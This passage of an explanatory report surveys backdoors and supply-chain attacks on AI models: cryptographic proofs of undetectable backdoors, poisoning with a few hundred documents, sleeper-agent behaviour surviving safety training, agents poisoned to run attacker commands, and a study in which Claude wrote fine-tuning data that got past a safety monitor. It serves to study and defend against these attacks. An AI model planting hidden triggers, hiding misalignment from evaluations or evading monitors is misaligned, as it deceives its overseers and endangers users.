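A trigger can be common in use and still out of an adaptive tester's reach only if somebody on the deployment side knows something that the tester doesn't. Srivastava proves that such triggers are possible under a standard cryptographic assumption. In the extreme case, the model misbehaves on every real request, and no tester with realistic computing power can distinguish it from a safe one. The result fails if the tester can run the calculation that the model uses to recognise triggers, because the tester could then produce triggers at will. Srivastava cautions that all these bounds concern models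 built to be as hard to test as possible, and don't imply that ordinary trained models behave like this.

### Backdoors that no practical number of queries can find

Cryptographers had already asked what a dishonest developer could do with such a secret. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model to approve or reject loan applications. The model does well when the bank tests it on applications the company has never seen. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The company could sell these alterations to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank's tests wouldn't reveal the scheme, because applications altered in the right way practically never occur by chance.

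The paper defines two ways such a backdoor can be undetectable. Both definitions compare the backdoored model with one the company trained honestly.

A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient tester limited to sending queries can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. It is *white-box undetectable* if no efficient tester can tell whether a model contains the backdoor, even with a complete description of the model, including every weight.

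"Efficient" here means that the tester's computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key. A 128-bit key, a common length in encryption, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a tester who tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

The black-box theorem applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Computers use these signatures to check that a software update came from its maker, so a way to forge them would do much more harm than a dishonest loan classifier. A tester who can send the same queries to both the honest model and the dishonest one still can't find a difference. Even catching one altered application wouldn't help the bank make another.

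The white-box theorem is much narrower and applies to two training methods: random Fourier features, and networks with a single hidden layer of random "ReLU" units, which output zero for any negative input. Both rely on a large set of random numbers that the developer draws at the start. The proof for the first method assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The proof for the second assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network, a task known as the planted clique problem. If these assumptions hold, the bank could inspect the weights, the training data and even the random numbers without learning whether the model has a backdoor.

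Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted developer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. This seems right when testers can only query the model, but it is much less certain when they have access to its internals.

### How far the proofs reach

The 2022 theorems show what a capable and malicious developer could do, but they are not evidence that anyone has done it or that backdoors found in practice are so well hidden.

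The black-box theorem matters most for the insurer because it concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and the claims assistant does something similar when it decides whether to pay. A developer who wanted to hide a rule from the testing firm could presumably use the same approach. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the rule would stay hidden from someone who inspects the weights, where the added mechanism might be easy to spot. It is therefore a strong argument for giving testers more than a customer account.

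The white-box theorem doesn't apply to the models people use, though it would undermine that argument if it did. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) note in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that the theorem's single-layer networks "bear little resemblance" to the deep networks in use.

A second problem, which Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, is that the lattice-based backdoor gives its owner less power than other people can get without the key. Someone who knew nothing about the backdoor could find slight changes to an input that mislead the model more effectively. The bank in the example could not detect the backdoor, but it would face a worse threat from ordinary attackers.

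In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to neural networks in general, provided the developer obfuscates every model before releasing it. Obfuscating a model means turning it into a program that does the same job but that nobody can understand, which companies might want to do to protect trade secrets. The proof assumes a very strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, along with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. For language models, it also assumes a reliable way to hide a message in ordinary text, which the researchers don't build. They describe their constructions as "purely theoretical".

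Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical. They also object that the theorem requires even the honest models to be obfuscated, unlike the models that developers normally train. Developers don't currently release language models obfuscated in this way, so an auditor could reject one without having to decide whether it contained a backdoor.

Two results from 2026 come closer to real systems. Choudhary and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to already trained image classifiers, including modern designs, but not to language models. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a version for some deep networks that holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power, apart from a small statistical difference. The backdoor's owner can change an input greatly while barely changing the output, and nobody else can do this efficiently under standard cryptographic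 assumptions.

The theorem requires that the network's first layer consist of fixed random numbers that compress the input, that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers within a limited range. Today's large language models don't begin with such a layer. But the theorem shows that white-box undetectability is possible in more than very shallow networks, and it would be unwise to assume that nobody will extend the proofs to language models.

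These attackers all control something the dishonest claims handler doesn't, such as the weights, the random numbers used in training or the program that the developer releases. The handler can only alter the archive of old conversations. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an important class of attacks like the handler's can't have the same protection.

The proof covers backdoors whose rule enters the model only through the labels (the answers attached to the training examples). If training on these examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker can't teach it to the model either.

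Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker used 10,000 examples with the trigger, and the defender got a labelled sample of the same size. When the rule was learnable, the attacked models recognised it in new inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule was one that gradient-based training is known to fail on, both did no better than chance. The attacked models had memorised most of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new inputs.

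This result helps an investigator who already has examples of the backdoor at work, perhaps from a series of suspicious payments. It is less useful to the firm that tests the assistant before launch. Kaneko's defender has white-box access and a representative set of triggered inputs, and black-box testing is hard because those inputs are difficult to obtain.

Kaneko also tried to get the examples from the model itself, using an existing tool that searches the weights for likely triggers. This worked well when the trigger was one string of text, or two that had to appear together. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten, most attempts did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. So white-box access can supply the missing examples for fairly simple triggers, but this gets harder as triggers become more complex.

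Real backdoors can also be much less precise than the ones that are possible in theory. Kaneko installed three published backdoors, triggered by a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern in the words. They fired on 76 to 89 per cent of the inputs that contained the trigger, but also on 9 to 18 per cent of those that didn't. If ordinary claims set off a backdoor anywhere near that often, a tester would probably notice within a few dozen queries. An attacker who wants to avoid this needs a more precise trigger, and may need more control over the training to get one.

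### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Users might be able to remove even a perfectly hidden backdoor if they clean every model as a precaution. The 2022 paper's co-author Or Zamir compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there aren't any. There are several proposals for cleaning a model this way.

The developer could use existing cryptographic methods to prove that it followed an agreed training procedure, and the bank could reject the model if the developer had departed from it. But Goldwasser and colleagues note that their white-box backdoors follow the normal procedure exactly and tamper only with the random numbers it uses. The bank would therefore have to supply those numbers itself or check where they came from. Producing the proof would also take considerably more computing than the training alone.

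A more serious difficulty is that the bank has to know the correct procedure. This may be realistic for a customer who only rents computing power. But the insurer is also paying for the developer's expertise, and it couldn't write down the right way to train a language model and ask for proof that the developer had followed it.

The 2022 paper shows that the customer may also fail to disrupt a hidden backdoor by training the finished model a little further. An attacker can design the black-box theorem's backdoors to survive further training by the usual gradient methods. The paper leaves open how far this is true of the white-box backdoors.

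Another suggestion is randomised evaluation, in which the bank makes several copies of each application, adds random noise to each copy, runs the classifier on them and combines the answers. If the backdoor depends on a delicate change to the application, the noise should destroy that change. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that withstands it, and if the bank keeps increasing the noise, it will eventually spoil the honest decisions as well.

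*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) identifies the underlying weakness of randomised evaluation, which asks the model about inputs close to the suspicious one. An attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy. The paper instead proposes asking about random inputs from anywhere in the normal range and using the responses to work out the answer for the suspicious input.

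Suppose the correct payment for a claim is always £100 plus 80 per cent of the repair cost, and someone has planted a false answer in the insurer's model for repairs costing £5,000. The insurer asks the model about two randomly chosen costs instead, say £2,000 and £3,500, and gets £1,700 and £2,900. A straight line through those two points gives £4,100 for a £5,000 repair, which is the right answer whatever the attacker planted. One of the random costs might also have a false answer, so the insurer repeats the process and takes the median.

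This defence needs only black-box access, so deeper access isn't the only response to a backdoor that queries can't find. It works only if somebody knows what kind of rule the correct answers follow. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their 2024 results for answers that are close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for a class of functions that includes small decision trees. The errors can also grow. In the basic method for linear formulas, if 100 numbers describe each claim, the model's usual answers have to be 2,000 times more accurate than the answers the method guarantees. Nobody has shown that a language model's replies to customers follow a rule simple enough for this defence, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

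The insurer has one more advantage over the firm that tests the assistant before launch, because when someone uses the backdoor, the triggered claim arrives at the insurer's own system. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies a defender who has the model's full description and judges one input at a time. This defender only has to recognise the trigger, without searching for it.

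"Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation" proves that an efficient defence against backdoors exists for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For small decision trees, under a simplifying assumption about the inputs, checking whether an input triggers a backdoor takes no longer than running the tree once. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size. Large neural networks can represent such programs, so no general guarantee is available for them.

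Even the positive results hold only if the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has settled on the original model. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who could choose the trigger would find it too easy to hide a backdoor. The dishonest claims handler chose the odd expression, so the insurer couldn't rely on this guarantee.

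## What tampering with data or training leaves visible in outputs

The dishonest claims handler, unlike the attackers in the cryptographers' proofs, controls only some old conversations. Most people who could tamper with a language model likewise have access to only one of the materials that go into it.

A tester can look for tampering in the assistant's answers or in the materials used to build it. The table lists these materials in roughly the order they enter the pipeline. The last row applies to companies that download a finished model instead of paying a developer for one.

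| Material | Who could alter it | What a user might notice | Record that would show the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish or edit a page | Usually nothing until a trigger appears | Dated copies of each page, with its address |
| Bought or donated data | The supplier, or any contributor to an open dataset | Usually nothing, or a slant on one topic | A version history that names each contributor |
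| Human ratings | The raters, or the contractor that employs them | Bad answers that the model gives only in certain conditions | Each rating with the rater's identity, and second ratings by other people |
| Text written by another model | Whoever controls that model or its instructions | A trait that nothing in the text explains | The model, version and instructions that produced each batch |
| Fine-tuning set | The customer's staff, and anyone whose words enter the archive | A change in this customer's assistant only | A log of edits, and an untouched copy of the originals |
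| Downloaded checkpoint | Whoever trained, edited or published the file | Possibly better performance than the original | The original weights, and a signed record of later training |

Tampering without a trigger, such as a bias against claims from one town, is the easiest to see because it shifts the system's average outputs. A backdoor doesn't change them, which is why most of the research is about backdoors.

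### Web pages and the 250 documents

Developers collect pretraining text from sites that anyone can write on. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker could exploit this in practice. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports their estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that controlling 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data was enough to plant several kinds of backdoor.

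If an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, tampering with a larger model would take more documents. At a threshold of 0.1 per cent, an attacker targeting a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads) would have to get 260 million tokens into the training set, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

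Souly and colleagues tested whether a poisoning attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set and trained three models for every combination, 72 in all.

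The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure this, the researchers took 300 test prompts, had each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. If a language model gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*).

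If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text has a perplexity of 20. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity by more than 50, because by then the text had visibly broken down.

Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack didn't work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it from the attack.

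The team also resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The model stayed in English when the researchers gave it a phrase that resembled the trigger, so a tester who came close to the right phrase would have seen no sign of the tampering.

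The gibberish result supports only limited conclusions about more dangerous behaviour. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, while many harmful behaviours can be measured only after fine-tuning. But a model only has to break down to produce gibberish, whereas the claims handler's rule requires an assistant that works normally and gets one particular decision wrong. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more documents.

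The study also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. A backdoor planted with 250 documents might therefore be gone from the finished product.

### Whether planted behaviour survives safety training

The best-known study of whether backdoors survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to write secure or insecure code depending on a detail in the prompt, according to a blog post by the security company AISLE, *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that a range of safety-training methods failed to remove the backdoors. Souly and colleagues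 add that larger models were more likely to keep them.

Hubinger and colleagues, though, trained the behaviour into the model directly rather than planting it during pretraining, and somebody who edits web pages can't do that. Zhang and colleagues poisoned pretraining data, and their backdoors, which made models produce gibberish, survived two kinds of later training. But those models were trained on less text than a developer would normally use, so Souly and colleagues called the evidence inconclusive in October 2025.

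A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining through all the later stages of training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, at most 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. This training had three stages: sample answers, preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a program scores the results. The planted behaviour, far more specific than gibberish, was a command that would give an attacker control of the user's machine.

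The behaviour survived all three stages. In the largest model it appeared on 92.7 per cent of test prompts with one kind of trigger and on 10.5 per cent with another. These figures overstate how often the agent misbehaves on a single attempt, because the researchers gave it 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt showed the behaviour. If all prompts were equally susceptible, an agent that misbehaved in only 8 per cent of its attempts would score about 93 per cent, since 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and an attacker needs to succeed only once. But a tester who guessed the right trigger and tried it once could easily have seen nothing.

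With the more effective trigger, the success rate was 13.1 per cent in the smallest model, 51.9 per cent in the next and 92.7 per cent in the largest. Hu and colleagues fear that the trend will continue in larger models. Three small models are weak evidence for that, although Hubinger and colleagues' findings agree with it. The attack still sometimes worked on the largest model when only one token in 200,000 was poisoned. That is about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the number in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

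Tests without the trigger did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. On ordinary prompts, the poisoned agents produced the harmful command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples.

Corrective training works better against a related fault called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, behaves badly in unrelated conversations. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested 12 kinds of corrective training against each of 12 ways of causing the fault. Most of the corrections reduced misbehaviour to a low rate, whether or not they were related to the original cause.

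The paper measured that rate on a broad collection of prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that some remedies hide the fault instead of removing it, so the model passes standard evaluations but misbehaves in certain contexts. These findings can both be true, because a low rate on ordinary prompts is good evidence that a general fault has gone but says little about one that appears only under a particular condition.

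### Donated data and human ratings

Developers also use datasets that other people assembled. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, which describes the software company's own research, compares the most direct attack to slipping poison into a baker's bowl. An attacker could contribute bad examples to an open dataset that developers trust. Unlike the open web, such a dataset often has a list of contributions. If one contributor turns out to be dishonest, the developer can find everything that person added and retrain without it. The list doesn't show which contributors are dishonest, though, and an account name may not identify a real person.

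Later in training, human raters compare two replies and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices and uses that model's scores to train the assistant. A dishonest rater could mark the worse reply as better whenever a certain condition holds. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration by Rando and Tramèr, who planted a backdoor this way.

The number of poisoned ratings needed seems to favour the defender here. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rando and Tramèr's attack failed to produce a backdoor that worked for harmful requests in general when less than about 5 per cent of the ratings were poisoned. In a set of 100,000 ratings, a lone attacker would have to submit 5,000 bad ones, which would be conspicuous, and a developer who gave some of the same pairs to other raters could see who kept disagreeing. The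 near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found may therefore not hold at every stage of training.

### Text written by other models

Developers also train models, called students, on text written by other models, called teachers. Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, an effect they call subliminal learning. In one experiment, a student acquired its teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers. The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Clarke and colleagues cite later work in which students also picked up backdoors and a tendency to cheat at tasks.

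Those lists contain no reference to owls for a reviewer to find. Clarke and colleagues also cite evidence that filtering by content doesn't reliably stop the transfer. A useful record identifies the teacher and the instructions it had, so that a developer who learns the teacher was faulty can discard everything it wrote.

Clarke and colleagues also found that mixing data from several sources can produce a behaviour that training on one source alone does not. They instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for users with one particular name. The lists contained no German, and a student model trained on them alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the instruction. A new student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a question contained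 the name, and never when it didn't. Longer training on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect.

One would expect clean data to dilute the poison. To explain why it did the opposite, Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple model. Let *T* be how strongly the student associates German with the task of continuing number lists, and *N* how strongly it associates German with the name. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so these examples require only that

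*T* + *N* = 1.

Training puts nearly all of the association into *T*, because the task makes up much more of each example than the name does, so a smaller adjustment is enough. The testers' ordinary questions contain no number lists, so the model answers them in English. The clean examples contain the same task without the German influence, so they require *T* = 0. That leaves *N* = 1, and the name alone now brings out the German.

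Clarke and colleagues offer this as a simplified hypothesis. It doesn't explain why one of their models learned the trait from poisoned lists alone, once it had enough of them. But it fits their finding that the clean data has to resemble the poisoned data: when they replaced the clean lists with general instruction data, no German appeared.

The effect also appeared, more weakly, with harmful behaviour. The researchers used examples in which an assistant is told to cheat on the test that will score its work, and does so. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7 per cent of unrelated questions under the same instructions, against 4.3 per cent for the untrained model. Adding clean examples to the training data raised the rate to 15.7 per cent. Under normal instructions, the rate stayed near the untrained model's level.

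These experiments used small models and purpose-built data, and nearly all of them involved a light form of fine-tuning. Other studies have found that clean data weakens poison or makes no difference. In one that Clarke and colleagues cite, subliminal learning almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. Still, testing suspect data in isolation looks less safe than before. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a test copy of the model only on conversations from a branch it distrusts, and finds nothing wrong. The same conversations could have a different effect in the full archive, where thousands of similar ones from other branches provide the contrast. The insurer would do better to test a model trained on the whole mixture, with questions that mention the suspect branch.

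### Reading the fine-tuning set

The handler's archive is much smaller than a pretraining set, but tampering could also work on a large archive. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. The Llama model's scores on standard tests were similar with and without the poison.

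The insurer can at least search its archive, by hand or with software. Suppose staff normally approve 70 per cent of claims, and the handler's odd expression occurs in 30 conversations that all end in approval. The probability of this happening by chance is 0.7³⁰, or about 1 in 44,000, which looks like strong evidence to someone who already suspects the expression. A reviewer with no suspect in mind has to check every expression in the archive, and if 50,000 of them occur 30 times each, about one will be followed by approval every time by chance. The reviewer would then have to examine the claims behind a short list of candidate expressions.

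Such statistics help only if the harmful lesson appears as a pattern in words and decisions. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) investigated what a screen for harmful content would miss. They asked Claude to write fine-tuning examples that would teach misaligned behaviour to a small experimental model and get past a monitor resembling those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

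The contest deliberately favoured Claude, which could practise against the monitor. An outside attacker may not be able to do that. The monitor is also only one of Anthropic's defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models. But the result undermines the idea that a dataset is safe because each item looks harmless. The researchers propose using such examples to test and improve future monitors.

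The backdoor could still be there even if the testing firm finds nothing wrong with the assistant's answers, the insurer's reviewers find nothing wrong with the archive, and both do their work well. They could also train two copies of the assistant, one with a suspect batch and one without, and compare them. That is affordable for a few thousand conversations but impractical for most questions about pretraining. Even then, the copies would differ only on questions that bring out the planted behaviour, so someone would have to think of those questions to detect it.

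### Downloaded checkpoints

Another insurer might save money by downloading a checkpoint, the file for an open-weight model that a stranger has already fine-tuned for insurance work. This insurer would have complete white-box access to the model but know almost nothing about its training.

Microsoft examined this risk for coding agents, which write programs and run commands on a developer's computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed study with Northeastern University, in which researchers planted backdoors in two open-weight models and tested them in three coding agents. The attack worked in up to 96.2 per cent of trials with the trigger.

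The poisoned models could also score higher than the clean original on standard benchmarks. Tampering made them worse at coding at first, but the researchers recovered most or all of the loss through further training. Someone comparing the checkpoints by score would have had a reason to choose a poisoned one. Syros and colleagues found coding agents harder to backdoor than ordinary chat models, but they also note that no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

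Bullwinkel and Minnich earlier advised testers to focus on complete products and on what real attackers do. Their later work is consistent with that advice, because a checkpoint from an unknown source could come from a real attacker. But it also shows that testing the complete product can miss a backdoor when the tester doesn't know the trigger.

A checkpoint can also change without any training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning an agent's model against its user by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up the network, though advanced AI agents could find the edits in the weights. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the technique needs no retraining, so even a perfect record of the training data would not reveal the edits. The insurer would need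 the original weights to compare with the file it received.

### What a record of origins can prove

Data provenance is a checkable record of where data came from and who changed it. Much of it relies on hashes, which are short strings that a program computes from files. Changing even one letter of a file gives a different hash. A digital signature on the hash shows who vouched for that version.

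Suppose the insurer's software computes a hash of every conversation as it ends and stores it where claims staff can't alter it. If the handler later changes 30 old conversations, those 30 will no longer match their stored hashes. Reviewers can then identify the changed files without guessing the trigger or understanding the rule, and restore the originals before the developer trains on the altered versions. Neither the testing firm's queries nor a careful reading of the archive would have found the tampering so directly.

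The method fails if the handler made the false decisions during the original conversations. Every hash would then match, because nobody changed the files afterwards. Similarly, a dated copy of a web page can prove what the page contained when the developer collected it, but the attacker may have edited the page the day before. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, concludes that hashes, signatures, dataset descriptions, component inventories and other records improve transparency but do not by themselves establish that a system behaves safely.

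A record is also useless if nobody compares it with what it describes. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in four leading coding agents that was disclosed in September 2026. The agents requested a reviewed version of each plugin by its hash but never checked that the installed code matched.

If Clarke and colleagues are right, certifying each batch of data separately doesn't establish what effect the batches will have together, so records also need to show which batches went into the same training run. Investigators can then use those records to design tests. If they know that one batch came from a particular garage or branch, they can put that name into the test questions, which is a much better guess than a random phrase. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing such marks of origin from the data before mixing it, though they haven't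 tested this.

The insurer can keep these records for its own conversations. Both the insurer and the firm it hired depend on the developer for records of the web pages, the ratings and the text from other models, since access to the weights would rarely supply that history.

### Laboratory attacks and known incidents

Every successful attack described here was a laboratory demonstration in which researchers poisoned their own models or data, knew the triggers and could measure the results. None of these studies reports that an outsider has planted a backdoor in a commercial language model through its training data. The related attacks that have been confirmed were on software. In November 2026, for example, attackers got code that steals login credentials into two releases of Microsoft's agent framework (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*).

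The lack of known cases is hard to interpret. Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems in general, points out that victims don't like to publicise attacks, attackers have no reason to, and the most successful operations may never become known. Since poisoned models can pass ordinary tests, few reports would reach the public whether such attacks were rare or fairly common. The lack of reports therefore doesn't prove that systems are safe, but it is also no reason to assume that backdoors are widespread.

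Evidence from real systems would have to come from developers who search their own training data and models and publish the results, even when they find nothing. They can do this for an older model only if they kept the data and its history.

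## Weak points in the software that trains, stores and serves a model

A developer could keep a complete history of its training data and still not know that someone had copied the finished model. Stealing a copy of the claims assistant's weights doesn't change its answers, because they depend on its weights and its input, and copying alters neither. The same is true of stealing customers' photos or the password to the payments system. The testing firm could send 3 million queries during any of these thefts and find no sign of it.

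Inspecting the weights wouldn't reveal a theft either, because the file contains no record of who has read it. Stealing the file differs from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers and has to send a great many queries to get them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers distillation.

### Code packages

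Engineers write only some of the software around a model. They install much of the rest as packages from public collections such as the Python Package Index (PyPI), and each package may bring in others that the engineers didn't choose. An attacker who publishes a malicious version of a popular package can reach every machine that automatically installs the latest release.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two releases of LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to models from different AI companies. The releases contained code that collected passwords and access keys and sent them to an outside server. The attack was discovered because of a bug. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), one release reached a FutureSearch machine along with a code editor plugin, then kept starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. FutureSearch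 looked for the release in LiteLLM's public source code and found no match.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, and a follow-up by FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The accounts disagree about when the block took effect. Neither download figure is a count of victims, because an automated system can download the same package many times a day.

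PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installs took whatever version was newest. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, and the malicious releases got about 780 a minute, according to PyPI's figures. FutureSearch found that 88 per cent of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious releases.

Anyone who compared the new releases with the public source code could have spotted the problem within minutes, without access to any AI model. A company that had installed one of the releases could have found the problem in its package list or its log of outgoing connections, but a tester with a customer account could not see those records.

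The LiteLLM team believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in its build process. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to a compromise of Trivy five days earlier.

The attack also affected Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A criminal group claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, a figure Mercor has not confirmed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Questioning the three companies' models would not have revealed that someone might have taken the methods used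 to train them.

### Model files that run code

A file of weights should contain only numbers, but some formats can also hold executable code. Python's pickle format, which developers have long used to save models, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include commands that the computer runs as it loads the file, before anyone queries the model. *Models Are Codes* (2024) lists backdoors, information theft and ransomware among the possible results.

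This is a problem for white-box testing because an auditor who loads a downloaded model to study its activations has already run whatever code came with it. Even if that code is malicious, the model may behave perfectly, because the code doesn't affect its answers.

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two such models to Hugging Face, which quickly removed them, according to CyberScoop. Hugging Face's scanner had missed both. It checked for a list of dangerous functions, so it could miss any that weren't listed, and it couldn't properly examine damaged files. The researchers found the malicious code by taking the files apart. Access to the files was enough to find it, as long as someone examined them without loading them in the usual way.

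Detecting a malicious file doesn't always stop people from using it. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes files on Hugging Face that ran commands, collected information about the machine and contacted outside servers when loaded in a controlled setting. Ali found them by automatically scanning recent uploads. Hugging Face had flagged them as unsafe, but on 5 May 2026 anyone could still download them.

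Developers can avoid this danger with formats such as safetensors, which hold the numbers and their labels but no commands. A buyer who insists on such a format still has to check any scripts that come with the model.

### Model-sharing sites

On a sharing site, people often judge a model by its name, description and popularity, and an impostor can copy the first two and inflate the third. On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter among the most popular projects on Hugging Face. The real Privacy Filter removes personal details from text, so the insurer might well want to use it on old claims conversations before sending them to the developer.

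HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a fake repository that copied OpenAI's description nearly word for word and included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. The page showed more than 200,000 downloads in a day, but HiddenLayer thought someone had probably inflated the number. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Hugging Face later disabled access to the repository.

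HiddenLayer's researchers found the malware in the project's public code. A user could have avoided it by reading the short script or checking which account OpenAI publishes from. A safe format for the weights wouldn't have helped, because the malicious code was in a separate file.

### Training clusters

Training a large model requires many machines, and many companies use Ray, an open-source framework, to divide the work among them. Ray runs whatever code its users submit and, in its usual configuration, doesn't require them to log in. Its makers expect the owner of a Ray cluster to keep strangers off the network. If the owner leaves the cluster open to the internet, strangers can run code on it.

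*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes an attack campaign that the security company Oligo found in early November 2025 and that may have begun in September 2024. More than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand when Oligo first studied the problem. Many of these servers may never have been breached, and some were decoys for catching attackers.

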